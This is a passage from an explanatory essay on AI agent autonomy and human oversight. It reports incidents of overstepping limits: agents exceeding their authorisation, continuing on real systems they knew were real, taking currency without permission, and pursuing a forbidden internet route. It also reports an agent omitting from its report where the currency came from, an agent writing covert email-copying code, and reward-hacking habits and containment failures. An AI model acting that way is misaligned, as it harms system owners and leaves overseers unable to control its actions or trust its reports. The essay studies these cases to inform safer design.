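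Stating an agent's limits can make it much less likely to exceed them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code matched versions of the same tasks. It never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1 per cent of cases when they removed that statement. An agent determined to get something for itself would have less reason to obey the statement, although it might behave well if a clear rule made misconduct easy to spot.

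Asking the user seems to help as well. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they had consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of other runs. The simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, so the benefit might be smaller with a busy person who approves them.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three Claude models that reached real organisations' systems because of a faulty test environment. Their prompts had said they had no internet access, but misunderstanding only partly explains their behaviour. The oldest model recognised that the systems were real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 also noticed, but then reasoned its way back to treating them as simulated. The newest, a research prototype, concluded they were real and stopped, though later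 than Anthropic would have liked.

OpenAI published another case in October. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that a model needed some test currency with no monetary value and took it from an account it had no permission to use. It had considered whether this was ethical and decided it was harmless. Its final report didn't mention where the currency came from. The model was still working on its assigned task, but it went ahead without the owner's permission because it expected no harm.

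Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that another OpenAI agent kept developing a forbidden way of connecting to the internet after it had found a different way to answer, and even after it had finished. The task can't explain this persistence, which could be a sign of a separate goal. It could also be something like habit, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever after it no longer wants the food.

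Bengio, quoted in Financiarul, suggests that such habits can form when training rewards cheating that the scoring program doesn't detect. Researchers could tell a habit from a goal by blocking the agent's usual method. An agent with a goal should look for another way to reach it, while one with only a habit should give up or keep trying the old method.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a case that is even harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote software to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran it. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions, but says it is uncertain.

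In most of these incidents, the agent pursued a goal it was given but did so badly, sometimes because of bad habits from training. None of them clearly shows an agent pursuing a lasting goal that it set for itself. Clearer limits should help an agent that misjudges what its user wants, but an agent that cheats because cheating earned rewards in training needs to be trained differently.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

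In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues review agent products and research and conclude that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They oppose building fully autonomous agents and prefer semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control and, in their view, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

The events of 2026 support their concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. His example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

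Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work in which people make the result worse. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches half of these errors but overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions. The error rate with the reviewer is 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49 per cent, so the agent makes fewer errors alone. The reviewer is still worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

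Others object to constant approval without defending full autonomy. The programmer Simon Willison says people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, because they stop paying attention. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks the actions, though he notes that it would not have stopped 11 per cent of the cases he discusses. Anthropic says good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This suits actions that a person can see and reverse in time, but it would not have helped Yue much, because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

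The two sides also use "fully autonomous" differently. Mitchell and colleagues mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, while Feng and colleagues mean an agent whose user can only watch or switch it off. An agent that works alone inside a sealed simulation is fully autonomous in Feng's sense but not in Mitchell's, so someone can accept Mitchell's conclusion and still allow Feng's first exception.

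That compromise depends on the model staying contained. The Claude models that reached real systems were supposed to be in a closed environment, but a configuration error let them out. AISI now says that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim about control and risk also needs qualifying, because the risk of giving up control depends on what the system can do. People leave thermostats unsupervised for months with little danger, since a thermostat can only turn the heating on and off. Giving up control adds far more risk when the system can move money, delete records or contact strangers. A rule against full autonomy would therefore have to limit what an unsupervised agent can affect as well as how long it may work alone.
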